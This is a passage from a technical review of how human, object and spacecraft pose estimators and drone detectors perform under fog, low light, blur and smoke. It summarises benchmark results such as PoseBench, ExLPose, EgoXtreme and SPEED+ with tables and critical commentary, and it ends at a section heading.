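Wang and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, each at five severities, to three datasets to make COCO-C, MPII-C and OCHuman-C. MPII shows people in everyday activities, and OCHuman shows 13,360 heavily overlapping people in 5,081 images. All the models were trained only on clean images. The table gives some of the results, averaged over severities. MPII has its own score, PCKh, which is the percentage of predicted keypoints that lie within a set fraction of the person's head size from the true position.

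| Corruption | HRNet-W32, COCO-C (AP) | HigherHRNet-W32, COCO-C (AP) | HRNet-W32, MPII-C (PCKh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 74.4 | 67.1 | 90.3 |
| Brightness | 70.3 | 60.6 | 88.5 |
| Fog | 65.2 | 54.9 | 86.1 |
| Pixelation | 59.4 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| JPEG compression | 56.9 | 35.0 | 88.7 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 43.3 | 73.8 |
| Contrast | 54.1 | 43.4 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.3 | 34.2 | 71.5 |
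| Defocus blur | 46.9 | 35.1 | 86.0 |
| Motion blur | 43.5 | 34.0 | 85.3 |
| Zoom blur | 19.2 | 12.5 | 56.0 |
| Mean of all 15 (mPC) | 53.0 | 39.9 | 80.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models perform fairly well under changes in brightness and weather, and worst under motion and zoom blur. The good result for fog is weak evidence of how they would perform in real fog, because ImageNet-C's simulated fog does not thicken with distance.

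The very low scores for zoom blur may be partly an artefact. This corruption averages a picture with enlarged copies of itself, so a wrist near the edge smears outwards while its label stays at the inner end of the smear. A network that places the wrist in the middle of the smear is therefore scored as wrong. This affects a detector's boxes less, because a shift of 10 pixels matters less for a whole person than for a wrist.

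Motion blur lowers HRNet-W32's score by 31 points on COCO-C but only 5 on MPII-C, where noise lowers it far more. PCKh, the score used on MPII-C, allows larger errors than the stricter OKS thresholds used on COCO-C, which would explain part of this difference. The people in MPII may also be larger in pixels, so that the same blur covers a smaller share of a limb. The ranking of corruptions depends on the dataset and the score, so it is not a general property of pose estimators.

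HigherHRNet-W32's relative drop was smaller still on OCHuman-C, where it kept 88% of its score, compared with 59% on COCO-C. But it scored only 40.0 on OCHuman's clean images, where overlap between people already made it fail on many of those it might otherwise have lost to corruption.

Networks with more capacity did better on corrupted images. At the same input size, a simple top-down design scored an mPC of 47.8 with a ResNet-50 backbone and 50.9 with the deeper ResNet-152. Enlarging the input from 256 × 192 to 384 × 288 pixels raised the ResNet-50 version's clean score by 1.8 points but left its mPC almost unchanged, at 47.7. The extra pixels probably add little where the corruption has removed the fine detail. Wang and colleagues also propose a training method, AdvMix, to make these models more robust.

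### Sixty models in PoseBench

PoseBench uses ten corruptions, fewer than the 15 used by Wang and colleagues, but covers many more models. Ma and colleagues tested 60 variants of 15 methods, including the transformer networks that appeared after the earlier benchmark. They corrupted images from COCO, OCHuman and AP10K, a collection of 10,015 pictures of animals from 54 species. Both groups call their corrupted COCO images COCO-C, but the corruptions differ, so the scores are not comparable.

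The table shows mAP on the corrupted COCO images for three top-down models (SimpleBaseline, HRNet and the large transformer ViTPose-H) and one bottom-up model, HigherHRNet.

| Corruption | SimpleBaseline, ResNet-50 | HRNet-W32 | ViTPose-H | HigherHRNet-W32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 71.8 | 74.9 | 78.8 | 67.7 |
| Motion blur | 39.2 | 43.3 | 46.4 | 34.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.9 | 50.9 | 64.7 | 36.1 |
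| Impulse noise | 47.3 | 52.1 | 65.5 | 37.1 |
| Pixelation | 56.2 | 58.5 | 69.2 | 42.6 |
| JPEG compression | 53.2 | 56.5 | 67.0 | 35.9 |
| Fewer colours | 57.7 | 61.2 | 69.5 | 51.1 |
| Brightness | 66.7 | 70.7 | 76.6 | 61.1 |
| Darkness | 48.6 | 52.7 | 59.8 | 40.6 |
| Low contrast | 48.3 | 54.9 | 64.5 | 44.2 |
| Black masks over joints | 59.1 | 62.6 | 66.9 | 54.0 |
| Mean | 52.3 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 43.7 |

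ViTPose-H scores highest of the 60 models on both clean and corrupted COCO images. On corrupted images, it keeps 82% of its clean score, compared with 73% for SimpleBaseline. Models with higher clean scores generally also keep a larger share of their score on corrupted images.

ViTPose-H scores 18 points higher than SimpleBaseline under Gaussian noise but only 7 points higher under motion blur, which is no more than its lead on clean images. Newer networks handle noise much better, but motion blur still lowers even the best model's score by about two-fifths. A likely reason is that a network can average out noise over neighbouring pixels, whereas blur has already mixed a person's arm with the background.

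The result for darkness is probably too favourable, as in Pettersen and Zhu's test, because the software lowers pixel values (to a fifth at the strongest level) without adding noise. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated all their corruptions and that results may differ for real ones.

The top-down models may again have benefited from boxes taken from the clean images. HRNet-W32's score of 74.9 on clean images is close to the 74.4 that Wang and colleagues got with detected boxes, and Ma and colleagues don't describe rerunning a detector on the corrupted images. If they reused the clean boxes, the bottom-up models' large losses, such as HigherHRNet's fall to 35.9 under JPEG compression, are not evidence that bottom-up systems are less robust in practice.

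Comparisons between models of the same kind are more reliable. The clearest results concern these design choices:

- **Heatmaps or direct coordinates.** Poseur, which predicts joint coordinates directly instead of through a heatmap, scored 68.5 with masked joints in its best version, against 66.9 for ViTPose-H, despite a slightly lower clean score. Ma and colleagues suggest that direct prediction makes better use of the rest of the body to infer a hidden joint.
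- **Training data.** Adding three more human pose collections to COCO raised a mid-sized ViTPose from 59.5 to 60.9 on corrupted images. Its clean score rose slightly more, so the share it kept barely changed.
- **Input size.** For the ResNet-50 SimpleBaseline, a larger input raised the clean score by 1.2 points but lowered the corrupted one by the same amount. Three stronger models gained a little on both.
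- **Post-processing.** A method called UDP, which corrects small errors in how software converts a heatmap into coordinates, raised HRNet-W32's corrupted score by 0.9 points. The paper's introduction lists post-processing among the factors that significantly improve robustness, but the share of the clean score that the model kept was 75.2% with and without UDP.

Under the three lighting corruptions, the ResNet-50 SimpleBaseline kept 64% of its clean score on animals (AP10K), compared with 76% on people (COCO). Under compression and colour loss, it kept 87% on animals and 78% on people. Ma and colleagues attribute this to fur, which is often a single colour similar to the surroundings, so a model needs good contrast to pick out an animal but loses little when fine colour differences disappear. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, robustness figures for people in ordinary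 clothing may not apply to people in camouflage or in clothes that match the ground.

### Video and 3D pose

Some systems add another stage, called a lifter, that estimates the body's 3D pose from 2D keypoints in successive video frames. The lifter does not process the images, so errors from the detector and the keypoint network carry over into its estimate.

Lifting a 2D pose to 3D can also enlarge errors in the 2D pose. For example, a forearm 25 cm long, parallel to the image plane and 10 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 25 pixels long in the image. If blur shifts the estimated wrist position 3 pixels towards the elbow, equivalent to 3 cm at that distance, the forearm appears 22 pixels long. A lifter that assumes the correct arm length would then infer that the forearm is tilted towards or away from the camera, with the wrist √(25² − 22²), or about 12 cm, nearer or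 farther than the elbow.

In *Improving the Robustness of 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Hoang, Zehni and colleagues (2024) corrupted two video collections to make test sets for lifters, called Human3.6M-C and HumanEva-I-C. The corruptions include motion blur, pixel noise and temporary occlusion of part of the body. They report that leading lifters generalised poorly to the corrupted videos.

Hoang and colleagues proposed two remedies and found that both consistently improved robustness. The first adds random errors to the 2D keypoints during training, so that the lifter learns to tolerate inaccurate positions. The second gives the lifter each keypoint's confidence score, so that it can put less weight on a doubtful wrist and more on the other joints and frames. This can help only if the 2D network's confidence scores fall when bad conditions make its keypoints wrong.

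Video should help most when a body part is hidden briefly. If a hand disappears behind a post for five frames, its positions before and after limit where it could have been. Fog or darkness degrades all the frames, so neighbouring frames add much less information.

### Labelling joints in near darkness

*Human Pose Estimation in Extremely Low-Light Conditions* (2023) presents *ExLPose*, a dataset made with two cameras so that joints too dark to see can still be labeled. The cameras photograph the same scene at the same moment with the same exposure time, but one receives far less light. The two pictures are aligned, so a joint position that an annotator marks in the bright picture is also correct in the dark one.

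According to *Domain-Adaptive 2D Human Pose Estimation via Dual Teachers in Extremely Low-Light Conditions* (2024), the dark test pictures have a hundredth of the light, a loss of 6.6 stops. For the pixel in the earlier example, which collects 1,000 photons in good light, this would cut the signal-to-noise ratio, including read noise, from about 31 to 1.7. The test pictures are about two stops darker than the strongest setting in AegisBench, at which no detector found anyone. Unlike AegisBench's software, the second camera produces real sensor noise.

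*Robust Low-Light Human Pose Estimation through Illumination-Texture Modulation* (2025) describes a dataset of 2,556 pairs of bright and dark pictures from 251 scenes, showing 14,215 people with up to 14 labelled joints each. Researchers train on 2,065 pairs and test on the other 491, with separate scores for the bright pictures and for normal, hard and extreme low light. Each pair shows the same people in the same poses, so the difference between a model's bright and dark scores measures the effect of lost light almost directly, and few other tests of real images are this well controlled.

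The control also leaves out part of what makes night difficult. The cameras recorded these scenes in daytime, so the pictures have no street lamps, headlights or deep shadows beside bright areas. Because both cameras use the same exposure time, the dark pictures lack the extra motion blur that longer exposures cause at night.

A companion set, ExLPose-OCN, covers some of these gaps with 360 pictures taken at night with two other cameras. *Domain-Adaptive 2D Human Pose Estimation* calls it the more objective measure because the darkness is real. But these pictures have no bright counterparts, so annotators had to label the dark images by hand, and the labels are probably least accurate where the scene is darkest. A model's score on this set also reflects the different cameras and places. The two sets are best used together, the paired pictures to measure the effect of light and the night pictures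 to check whether a model also works in real night scenes.

### Arm signals to a drone in fog

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a rescue drone could follow a person's arm signals in fog. The person points left, points right, or stands in a neutral position that tells the drone to hover, so each misread pose can move the drone.

A small version of YOLOv11 for pose estimation, trained on COCO, finds the person and 17 keypoints. A set of fixed rules then converts the keypoints into a command:

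1. Measure the angle at each shoulder, between the trunk and the upper arm, and the angle at each elbow.
2. Count an arm as extended if the shoulder angle is 65° to 106° and the elbow angle is 100° to 180°.
3. If one arm is extended and the network has also located the other with a confidence of at least 0.5, follow the extended arm.
4. Otherwise, hover.

Because of step 3, an arm hidden by fog makes the drone hover rather than guess.

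The simulated test set has three worlds (a city, a forest and a walled space). In each world, the drone's camera views people from eight positions at each of five distances (1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 m). With three gestures, this gives 360 frames for each condition. One kind of fog is uniform and follows the Koschmieder model, with visibility defined by the 2% contrast threshold. The other is the simulator's own particle fog, which is patchy and hides a person beyond about 5 to 10 m.

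The table shows the percentage of frames in which the system read the gesture correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of neutral frames in which it issued a false command to turn.

| Input and method | Clear | 50 m | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m | Particle fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, fixed rules | 71 (4) | 76 (0) | 68 (0) | 43 (0) | 11 (0) | 28 (0) |
| Depth, fixed rules | 61 (0) | 61 (0) | 61 (0) | 55 (0) | 27 (0) | 36 (0) |
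| Both, fixed rules | 76 (5) | 79 (0) | 77 (0) | 57 (0) | 26 (0) | 41 (0) |
| Both, retrained network | 91 (11) | 91 (11) | 91 (13) | 88 (21) | 50 (14) | 86 (13) |

Pose estimation works better with colour images than with depth data in clear air, but the reverse is true in dense fog. When visibility is 5 m, three in five of the simulated people stand at or beyond that distance, so low scores are unavoidable. Combining colour and depth helps in most conditions, but at visibilities of 5 and 10 m it is no better than depth alone.

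The uniform fog favours depth over colour because the software deletes depth readings beyond the visibility distance and leaves nearer ones untouched, but fades the colour picture at every distance. A real depth sensor would lose accuracy gradually and pick up false readings from droplets. In the particle fog, which also scatters the depth sensor's signal, depth's advantage over colour shrinks to 8 points.

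In the paper's abstract, Pandey and colleagues claim a larger benefit, an average improvement of 46.7% from depth in fog. This figure comes from an earlier experiment and measures the network's confidence, not its accuracy. They read confidence scores by hand during simulated flights, and the average over nine foggy cases was 0.47 higher with depth. At the farthest distances, they recorded scores of 0.80 to 0.91 with depth. On the fixed test frames, the average at 7 to 10 m in particle fog was only 0.00 to 0.14. The later test is better evidence because it compares the system's output with known gestures.

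The retrained network is more accurate, but its false commands are a serious drawback. Suppose an operator points in 10 of every 100 frames and the system reads all 10 correctly. At a visibility of 10 m, it would also issue a command in about 19 of the 90 neutral frames, so about two in three commands would be false. Requiring several frames in a row to agree might remove some of these errors, but not errors that persist across those frames. With the fixed rules and colour pictures, the drone would miss most signals at this visibility but would not turn without a signal.

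Pandey and colleagues also tested videos of eight real people, filmed by a drone from roughly 6.5 to 8.4 m away. They used software to add uniform fog. In clear air, the fixed rules were right in 80% of frames for both colour and depth. But 8,727 of the 10,006 frames are neutral, so a system that always hovered would score 87%. Accuracy on pointing frames is more informative, at 75% for colour and 82% for depth. The system issued a false command in 17% to 19% of neutral frames.

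Depth was more accurate than colour at a visibility of 10 m (77% against 24%), but this is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the depth estimates came from clear frames, before the software added fog. Everyone stood within 10 m, so the fog barely changed the depth input. At a visibility of 5 m, the software deleted the depth readings for people at those distances, and accuracy was 0% for both inputs.

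Pandey and colleagues retrained a network on clear videos of some of these people and tested it on the others. It was correct on 99% of frames in clear air but 1% at a visibility of 10 m, so its accuracy in clear air did not predict its failure in fog.

### Pose from radar

Fog and smoke barely weaken radio waves, so radar could estimate pose where cameras fail. The *mmBody Benchmark* (2022) tested this with millimetre-wave radar, using a dataset for reconstructing the whole body in 3D. Rain and smoke affected the radar's results only slightly. The radar was less accurate than a depth camera in normal scenes but much more robust in extreme ones.

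The main limit of radar is its resolution, in distance as well as in angle. A radar can separate two reflections along the same line of sight only if their distances differ by at least ΔR = c/(2W), where c is the speed of light and W is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the radar transmits. *RadPose* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a 60 GHz communication device that senses people with the same signals it uses to send data. Its bandwidth is 1.23 GHz, so ΔR is 12.2 cm, and reflections from a hand held closer than that to the chest behind it can merge into one.

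A neural network combines five successive radar frames to estimate a skeleton, and a final stage enforces plausible bone lengths and joint angles. The average joint error was 16.2 cm in rooms included in the training data and 18.8 cm in new ones. Only 36% of joints in the familiar rooms and 30% in the new ones were within 10 cm of the labelled position. Wrists and ankles caused most of the errors because they are small. The average error was higher for squatting (21.6 cm) than for walking (13.2 cm) because squatting brings the joints close together.

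Even with errors of this size, a radar could probably distinguish a raised arm from a lowered one, because the wrist moves about 78 cm when a person raises a 55 cm arm from their side to the horizontal. It would be much less reliable for small hand signals. RadPose also handles only one person at a time, and its 6 m range is much shorter than a rescue drone or a car would need.

Finer resolution seems to help. Zhou and colleagues cite mmMesh, a dedicated radar system with a resolution of 3.8 cm, whose errors were 2.2 cm in a familiar room and 5.1 cm in a new one. But its tests covered only two rooms and eight set activities, while RadPose's subjects moved freely in 21 scenes, so resolution can't explain the whole difference in error.

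The labels are another weakness. Zhou and colleagues obtained them by running RTMPose, an existing pose estimator, on images from a depth camera next to the radar. The reported error therefore measures how much the radar's skeleton differs from the camera's, which has errors of its own. This labeling method also can't produce reliable labels in thick smoke or darkness, where radar would be most useful. A test in those conditions would need another source of true positions, such as motion sensors worn on the body.

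Zhou and colleagues tested occlusion by covering the radar's antennas with cloth or foam while leaving the camera uncovered. Cloth raised the average error from 12.5 to 15.0 cm, which they describe as a slight loss. But the share of joints within 10 cm fell from 43% to 29%, which would matter for a system that depends on limb positions. The experiment shows that the radar still works through light materials, but it did not include smoke, fog or rain. The mmBody results are more relevant for rain and smoke.

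## Estimating the position and orientation of objects in poor light and smoke

A robot reaching for a drill needs the drill's position and orientation. The drill's six-dimensional (6D) pose gives these as three numbers each. These six numbers determine where every point on a rigid object is, but a person's pose needs separate keypoints because joints bend.

### Measuring the error of a 6D pose

An estimate can be wrong by some centimetres and some degrees at once. The average distance error (ADD) combines the two. A program places a 3D model of the object at the true pose and again at the estimated pose, then averages how far each point has moved:

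ADD = (1/m) Σₓ ‖(Rx + t) − (R̂x + t̂)‖

Here x runs over m points on the model, R and t are the true rotation and position, and R̂ and t̂ are the estimates. A common rule is that a pose is correct if ADD is below 0.1d, where d is the object's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its points.

For a hammer 30 cm long, the limit is 3 cm, so an estimate 2 cm to one side is correct and one 4 cm too far away is wrong. If the position is right and only the orientation is wrong, the estimate passes with an error of up to about 23°, treating the hammer as a thin rod turned about its middle. Distance is the hardest part for a single camera to estimate, because it has to be worked out from the object's apparent size. At 1 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the hammer is 300 pixels long, and misjudging that length by 9 pixels causes a distance error of about 3 cm, which is the entire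 limit.

ADD is unfair to symmetric objects. A plain tin looks the same after half a turn about its axis, but every point on its side has moved. ADD-S therefore measures the distance from each point to the nearest point of the model in the other pose:

ADD-S = (1/m) Σₓ min_y ‖(Rx + t) − (R̂y + t̂)‖

With ADD-S, the turned tin has an error of zero. Some tests also report results at limits of 0.2d and 0.3d, which can be too loose for ADD-S. A thin rod whose centre is estimated correctly has an ADD-S of at most 0.25d, so it passes at 0.3d whatever its estimated orientation.

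### Matching a picture to a 3D model

Some estimators learn one object from many labelled pictures of it. Others can handle an object they have never met, provided they have its 3D model. A typical estimator of the second kind works in five steps:

1. Render the model from many directions to make a set of templates.
2. Find the object in the camera image and crop the image around it.
3. Compare features of the crop with those of the templates, and keep the most similar template.
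4. Match small patches of the crop to patches of the template. Each match links a pixel to a known point on the model, and geometry then gives the pose that puts those points on those pixels. This calculation is called perspective-n-point (PnP).
5. Render the model at that pose, compare the result with the picture and correct small errors.

Fading texture and edges affect steps 3 and 4 most, because dark or smoky patches look alike. PnP is usually run within RANSAC, a procedure that computes a pose from a few randomly chosen matches, counts how many other matches agree, and repeats. A random set of four matches is entirely right about once in 16 tries if half of all matches are right, but only about once in 10,000 if a tenth are. Step 5 makes only small corrections, so it cannot fix a bad initial pose.

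### EgoXtreme: tools, bats and fire extinguishers

*EgoXtreme* (Yoon, Han and colleagues, March 2026) presents 775 minutes of video from cameras in smart glasses. Fifteen people handled 13 objects in a blacked-out room of 2.4 × 2.6 m. They used tools at a bench, swung sports equipment, or searched for emergency supplies.

Of the room's eight kinds of lighting, three count as standard (fluorescent light, a bright lamp and a floodlight) and five as extreme (dim light, a headlamp, a flashlight, a rotating warning beacon and a green exit sign). A fog machine added smoke to some of the maintenance and emergency recordings.

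People can't reliably label dark, smoky frames by eye, so Yoon and colleagues measured the true poses with infrared cameras on the ceiling, which tracked reflective markers on the glasses and objects regardless of visible light. The average error after aligning this system with the glasses was 4.3 mm and 1.5°. The position error is small compared with a 3 cm limit, but more significant for a small assembly block. The researchers also checked the labels against the images, but only in frames where a person could see the relevant points.

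The tests covered three pose estimators that work from colour images and 3D models. FoundPose and GigaPose pass their results to a separate program for step 5, while PicoPose performs every step itself. All three received true bounding boxes. The table gives the percentage of poses within 0.1d.

| Scenario | Light | Smoke | FoundPose | GigaPose | PicoPose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Standard | No | 21.0 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
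| Maintenance | Extreme | No | 13.8 | 19.8 | 26.4 |
| Maintenance | Standard | Yes | 14.4 | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Maintenance | Extreme | Yes | 11.2 | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| Emergency | Standard | No | 6.3 | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| Emergency | Extreme | No | 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Emergency | Standard | Yes | 3.5 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| Emergency | Extreme | Yes | 0.1 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Sports | Standard | No | 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
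| Sports | Extreme | No | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

FoundPose often found too few matches for PnP, so it returned no pose. This lowers its score, but it is less misleading than returning a wrong pose because the user can tell that the estimate failed.

PicoPose scored lower when a detector had to find the objects first than when it was given the true boxes. At the loosest limit, 0.3d, its score fell from 77% to 41% in the maintenance scenes with standard light and no smoke, and from 36% to 1% in the emergency scenes with extreme light and no smoke.

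### Separating light, smoke and motion

Within a scenario, the objects and the room stay the same when the light changes, so the effect of light is fairly clear. Under extreme light, GigaPose and PicoPose lose more than half their score in the emergency scenes and a third to two-fifths in the maintenance scenes. The beacon and exit sign may be harder than a headlamp, which shines where the wearer is looking, but Yoon and colleagues report results only for the two groups of lights. Some of the drop in scores may come from motion, because a camera that lengthens its exposure in the dark also adds blur.

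Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SenseShift6D*, isolated light and camera settings much better. They fixed six household objects to a turntable in a darkroom and photographed each pose at five light levels, with many combinations of exposure and gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal). Accuracy varied considerably, even for estimators trained on the same objects. Always choosing the best colour and depth settings would have raised the scores of general-purpose estimators by up to 16 percentage points, but a practical method of choosing them gained little. The 16-point figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the best of hundreds of results is partly due to chance, but it suggests that some failures in poor light come from the camera's settings.

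Smoke in standard light lowered all three estimators' maintenance scores by just under a third. The emergency results are harder to interpret. PicoPose lost only 3 points at 0.1d, and at 0.3d it scored higher with smoke (73%) than without (68%). Smoke is unlikely to make a fire extinguisher easier to locate, so the recordings must differ in other ways, such as how people moved or where the patchy smoke drifted. Visibility in the smoke was not measured, so it is unknown how dense a fog would have the same effect.

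Poor light and smoke together did less harm than their separate effects would predict. In maintenance, each alone left PicoPose with about 67% of its score. If the two losses were independent, both together would leave 45%, or a score of 17.7, but PicoPose scored 21.0. Poor light and smoke probably made it miss many of the same poses.

Motion is the least well isolated of the three.

| Scenario | Average camera speed | Average object speed | PicoPose, standard light, no smoke |
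|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 0.03 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 39.3% |
| Emergency | 0.47 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 22.7% |
| Sports | 0.40 m/s | 1.37 m/s | 3.1% |

The pattern suggests that fast-moving objects harm pose estimates more than head movement does. But the objects also differ, from drills to first-aid kits to golf clubs, and sports equipment often extends beyond the edge of the picture. Recording the same racket held still and swung, under the same light, would separate the effect of motion from that of shape.

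GDRNPP, an estimator trained for particular objects, got 85% of the tennis racket's poses right in standard light and 74% in extreme light, while GigaPose got 9% and 6%. Most of GigaPose's failures with the racket therefore came from the estimator rather than from information lost to blur.

Using software to remove blur or haze, or to brighten dark images, before running PicoPose generally lowered its scores, even when the images looked better to people. In the emergency scenes, haze removal cut the score from 15% to 5%, apparently because it added noise where the smoke was uneven.

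Using earlier frames helped in some cases. Starting from the previous frame's pose usually made GigaPose worse, because fast objects had moved too far. A method that used the previous pose only when the current estimate looked doubtful raised the first-aid kit's score from 18% to 31% in standard light. Yoon and colleagues stress the benefit for sports, but at 0.1d that benefit was at most 3 points for any object.

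### SPEED+: a spacecraft under lamps

A satellite that repairs or removes another one must know the target's pose, and the target may have no working radio or markers. In orbit, no air softens the sunlight, so shadows are black and metal glares. Engineers can't photograph the target thousands of times in orbit before the mission, so they train their models on computer renderings.

To test such training, Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021), in *SPEED+*, combined 59,960 renderings of a satellite called Tango with pictures of a half-size physical model. One robot arm held the model and another moved the camera, at simulated distances of up to 10 m. Tracking cameras and the arms' own sensors supplied the true poses. There are two sets of lamp images:

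- Lightbox has 6,740 images under diffuse panels that imitate sunlight reflected from the Earth.
- Sunlamp has 2,791 images under an arc lamp that imitates direct sun.

The team generated 10,000 random poses and divided them at random among ten lighting arrangements. The lightbox and sunlamp sets therefore show the same model, through the same camera, in comparable poses. Comparing them is a good way to test the effect of lighting, although the image processing differed slightly.

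Comparing renderings with lamp images isolates the effect of lighting less well. *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) lists lighting and the spacecraft's surface texture as the main differences. The physical model also has tracking markers and mounting holes that the renderings lack. Park and colleagues removed sunlamp images in which glare prevented a person from judging the pose even roughly, so the set leaves out the worst cases.

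They trained three networks on 80% of the renderings and tested them on the other 20% and on the lamp images. The table gives the average error in orientation, which would be about 126° for a random guess.

| Network | Renderings | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 7.8° | 65.1° | 93.0° |
| KRN | 3.7° | 44.5° | 81.0° |
| HigherHRNet | 1.5° | 34.7° | 47.8° |

The best network's error was 23 times its error on renderings, even in the mild light of the panels. Park and colleagues attribute much of this increase to surface texture. Direct light added a further 13° to 36° of error.

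HigherHRNet, which also estimates human poses, uses heatmaps to locate 11 fixed points on the satellite. A perspective-n-point (PnP) solver then computes the satellite's position and orientation from those points. Later methods that locate known points or surfaces in this way recovered most of the lost accuracy.

| Method | Year | Trained with lamp images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
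| TangoUnchained | 2022 | Yes, unlabelled | 3.2° | 4.3° |
| lava1302 | 2022 | Yes, unlabelled | 6.7° | 2.7° |
| EagerNet | 2023 | No | 1.7° | 2.7° |
| SPNv3-B, three models | 2024 | No | 2.0° | 3.4° |
| FastPose-ViT | 2025 | No | 12.3° | 18.3° |
| DINOv3, 840M parameters, three models | 2026 | No | 1.2° | 1.6° |

The first two each won one half of a competition that Stanford University and the European Space Agency (ESA) held with this dataset. ESA acknowledges that mission developers would not normally have such test images before launch, but the organisers released them to encourage a wider range of methods. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) predicts the pose directly, without PnP, which may be why it does so much worse than its contemporaries.

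In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) obtained the 2026 result by adapting a large network already trained on ordinary images. They cropped the images using the true poses, so their figures exclude detection errors and are not exactly comparable with those for EagerNet, which has its own detector.

An average error also hides the rare, large mistakes that matter most for docking. Tango is nearly symmetric, and an estimator sometimes reports its mirror image. Church and Nikolian's best system was wrong by more than 30° in 0.1% of lightbox images and 0.2% of sunlamp images, or about seven and six images respectively. The failures they show come from smaller models and occur in images that are nearly black or have strong glare.

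### Testing on images from the training source

*Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (2022) points out that new renderings from the software that made the training images contain no distribution shift. Testing only on such renderings can lead a team to choose the wrong model. In *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, Park and D'Amico (2024) trained one network with five combinations of image changes. Of the five versions, the one without any of the three methods that distort texture had the lowest error on renderings, 0.64°, and the highest on lamp images, 6.5° and 13.2°. With all three methods, the error rose to 0.72° on renderings but fell to 4.7° and 8.5° on lamp images.

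Testing a model on images from its training source is more useful for checking whether the images contain enough information. When Park and colleagues trained KRN on lamp images and tested it on others from the same set, its error fell from 44.5° to 6.2° on lightbox and from 81.0° to 5.3° on sunlamp. The images therefore retained enough detail despite the glare, and the labels were sound. GDRNPP's result with the tennis racket supports the same conclusion for EgoXtreme. Neither result predicts performance in another room or in orbit, because the training and test images share the same lamps, cameras and objects.

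The lamp images are also gradually becoming a shared source for developing methods. Park and D'Amico note that EagerNet's training included image changes designed to imitate them, and Church and Nikolian used them to choose settings. They chose the final settings on half of the frames and scored the other half, with almost the same errors (1.2° and 1.5°), but both halves show the same model in the same laboratory.

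Flight pictures are the better check, and SPEED+'s researchers have 25 from the mission that carried Tango. In Park and D'Amico's tests, the network HRFormer-S did better than the larger of two MobileNetV3 networks on both lamp sets, but on the flight pictures its average error was 37.9°, compared with 2.5° for the MobileNetV3 network. Five upside-down estimates among the 25 pictures would be enough to produce an average that high, so the flight set can reveal a serious failure but is too small to rank the models that avoid one.

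## Training models on degraded images

Most of the detectors and pose estimators described so far were trained only on clean images. One remedy is to train them on degraded images as well. For example, training with distorted textures reduced the spacecraft networks' errors on lamp images. Engineers can also restore an image before detection, adapt a model to bad weather during use, or add another kind of sensor. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and a poorly designed test can exaggerate the benefit of any of them.

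### Adding fog to the training images

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images while keeping the original labels. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, measured its benefits and drawbacks for a system that detects drones in the sky. They trained one copy of the YOLOv5m detector on clear video frames and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy frames. Both copies had the same starting weights and settings. They then tested both on other videos, in clear air and at ten densities of synthetic fog.

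The table shows mAP averaged over lenient and strict IoU thresholds. The transmission is calculated from the study's fog formula for the centre of a full 1920 × 1080 pixel frame.

| Fog density (β) | Transmission at the centre | Trained on clear frames | Trained on clear and foggy frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1 | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
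| 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Training on foggy images raises the score at every fog density, with the largest gain, 0.320, at β = 0.09. The score still collapses in the densest fog, and the training lowers it by about 9% in clear air.

The size of this drop in accuracy depends on the measure. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, mAP in clear air fell only from 0.956 to 0.938, so much of the drop at stricter thresholds probably comes from boxes that fit slightly less well. Recall fell by almost as much as precision (0.023 and 0.025), although Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms rather than misses.

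The better choice of detector depends on how often there is fog. By the averaged mAP, the fog-trained detector does better overall if fog at β = 0.09 is present more than about 14% of the time, and by mAP50, if it is present more than 3% of the time. An operator could avoid the trade-off by switching between two detectors. *TTA-DAME* (2025) describes a system for variable driving conditions that uses a classifier to select a separate detector for night images.

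The fog in the drone study is a rough approximation because the videos have no depth measurements. The software treats the centre of each frame as the farthest point and the corners as the nearest, whatever the scene contains, so the fog is thickest where the camera operators usually keep the drone. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe densities of 0.05 to 0.10 as light to moderate, but only 11% of the light from the centre gets through at 0.05, and only 1% at 0.10. At the highest density, the centre has almost no contrast left, so the few drones that the fog-trained detector still finds are probably nearer the edges.

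Similar trade-offs occur with other sensors. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a detector that combined lidar and a camera. Mixed training recovered 26.7 of the 42.7 points the detector lost in synthetic fog, but reduced its performance in clear conditions by about 8%.

Augmentation can also fail. *TTA-DAME* reports that augmentation intended to help in fog and heavy rain lowered the system's overall performance, possibly because the labels stay the same even where the weather hides the object, so the detector learns to report objects that are not visible in the image. Using their first-failure method, Pettersen and Zhu found that training with synthetic weather raised the robustness of a racing car's cone detector from 83.9% to 89.6%, but that further training lowered it slightly, which they suspect is a form of forgetting.

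### Retraining detectors for darkness

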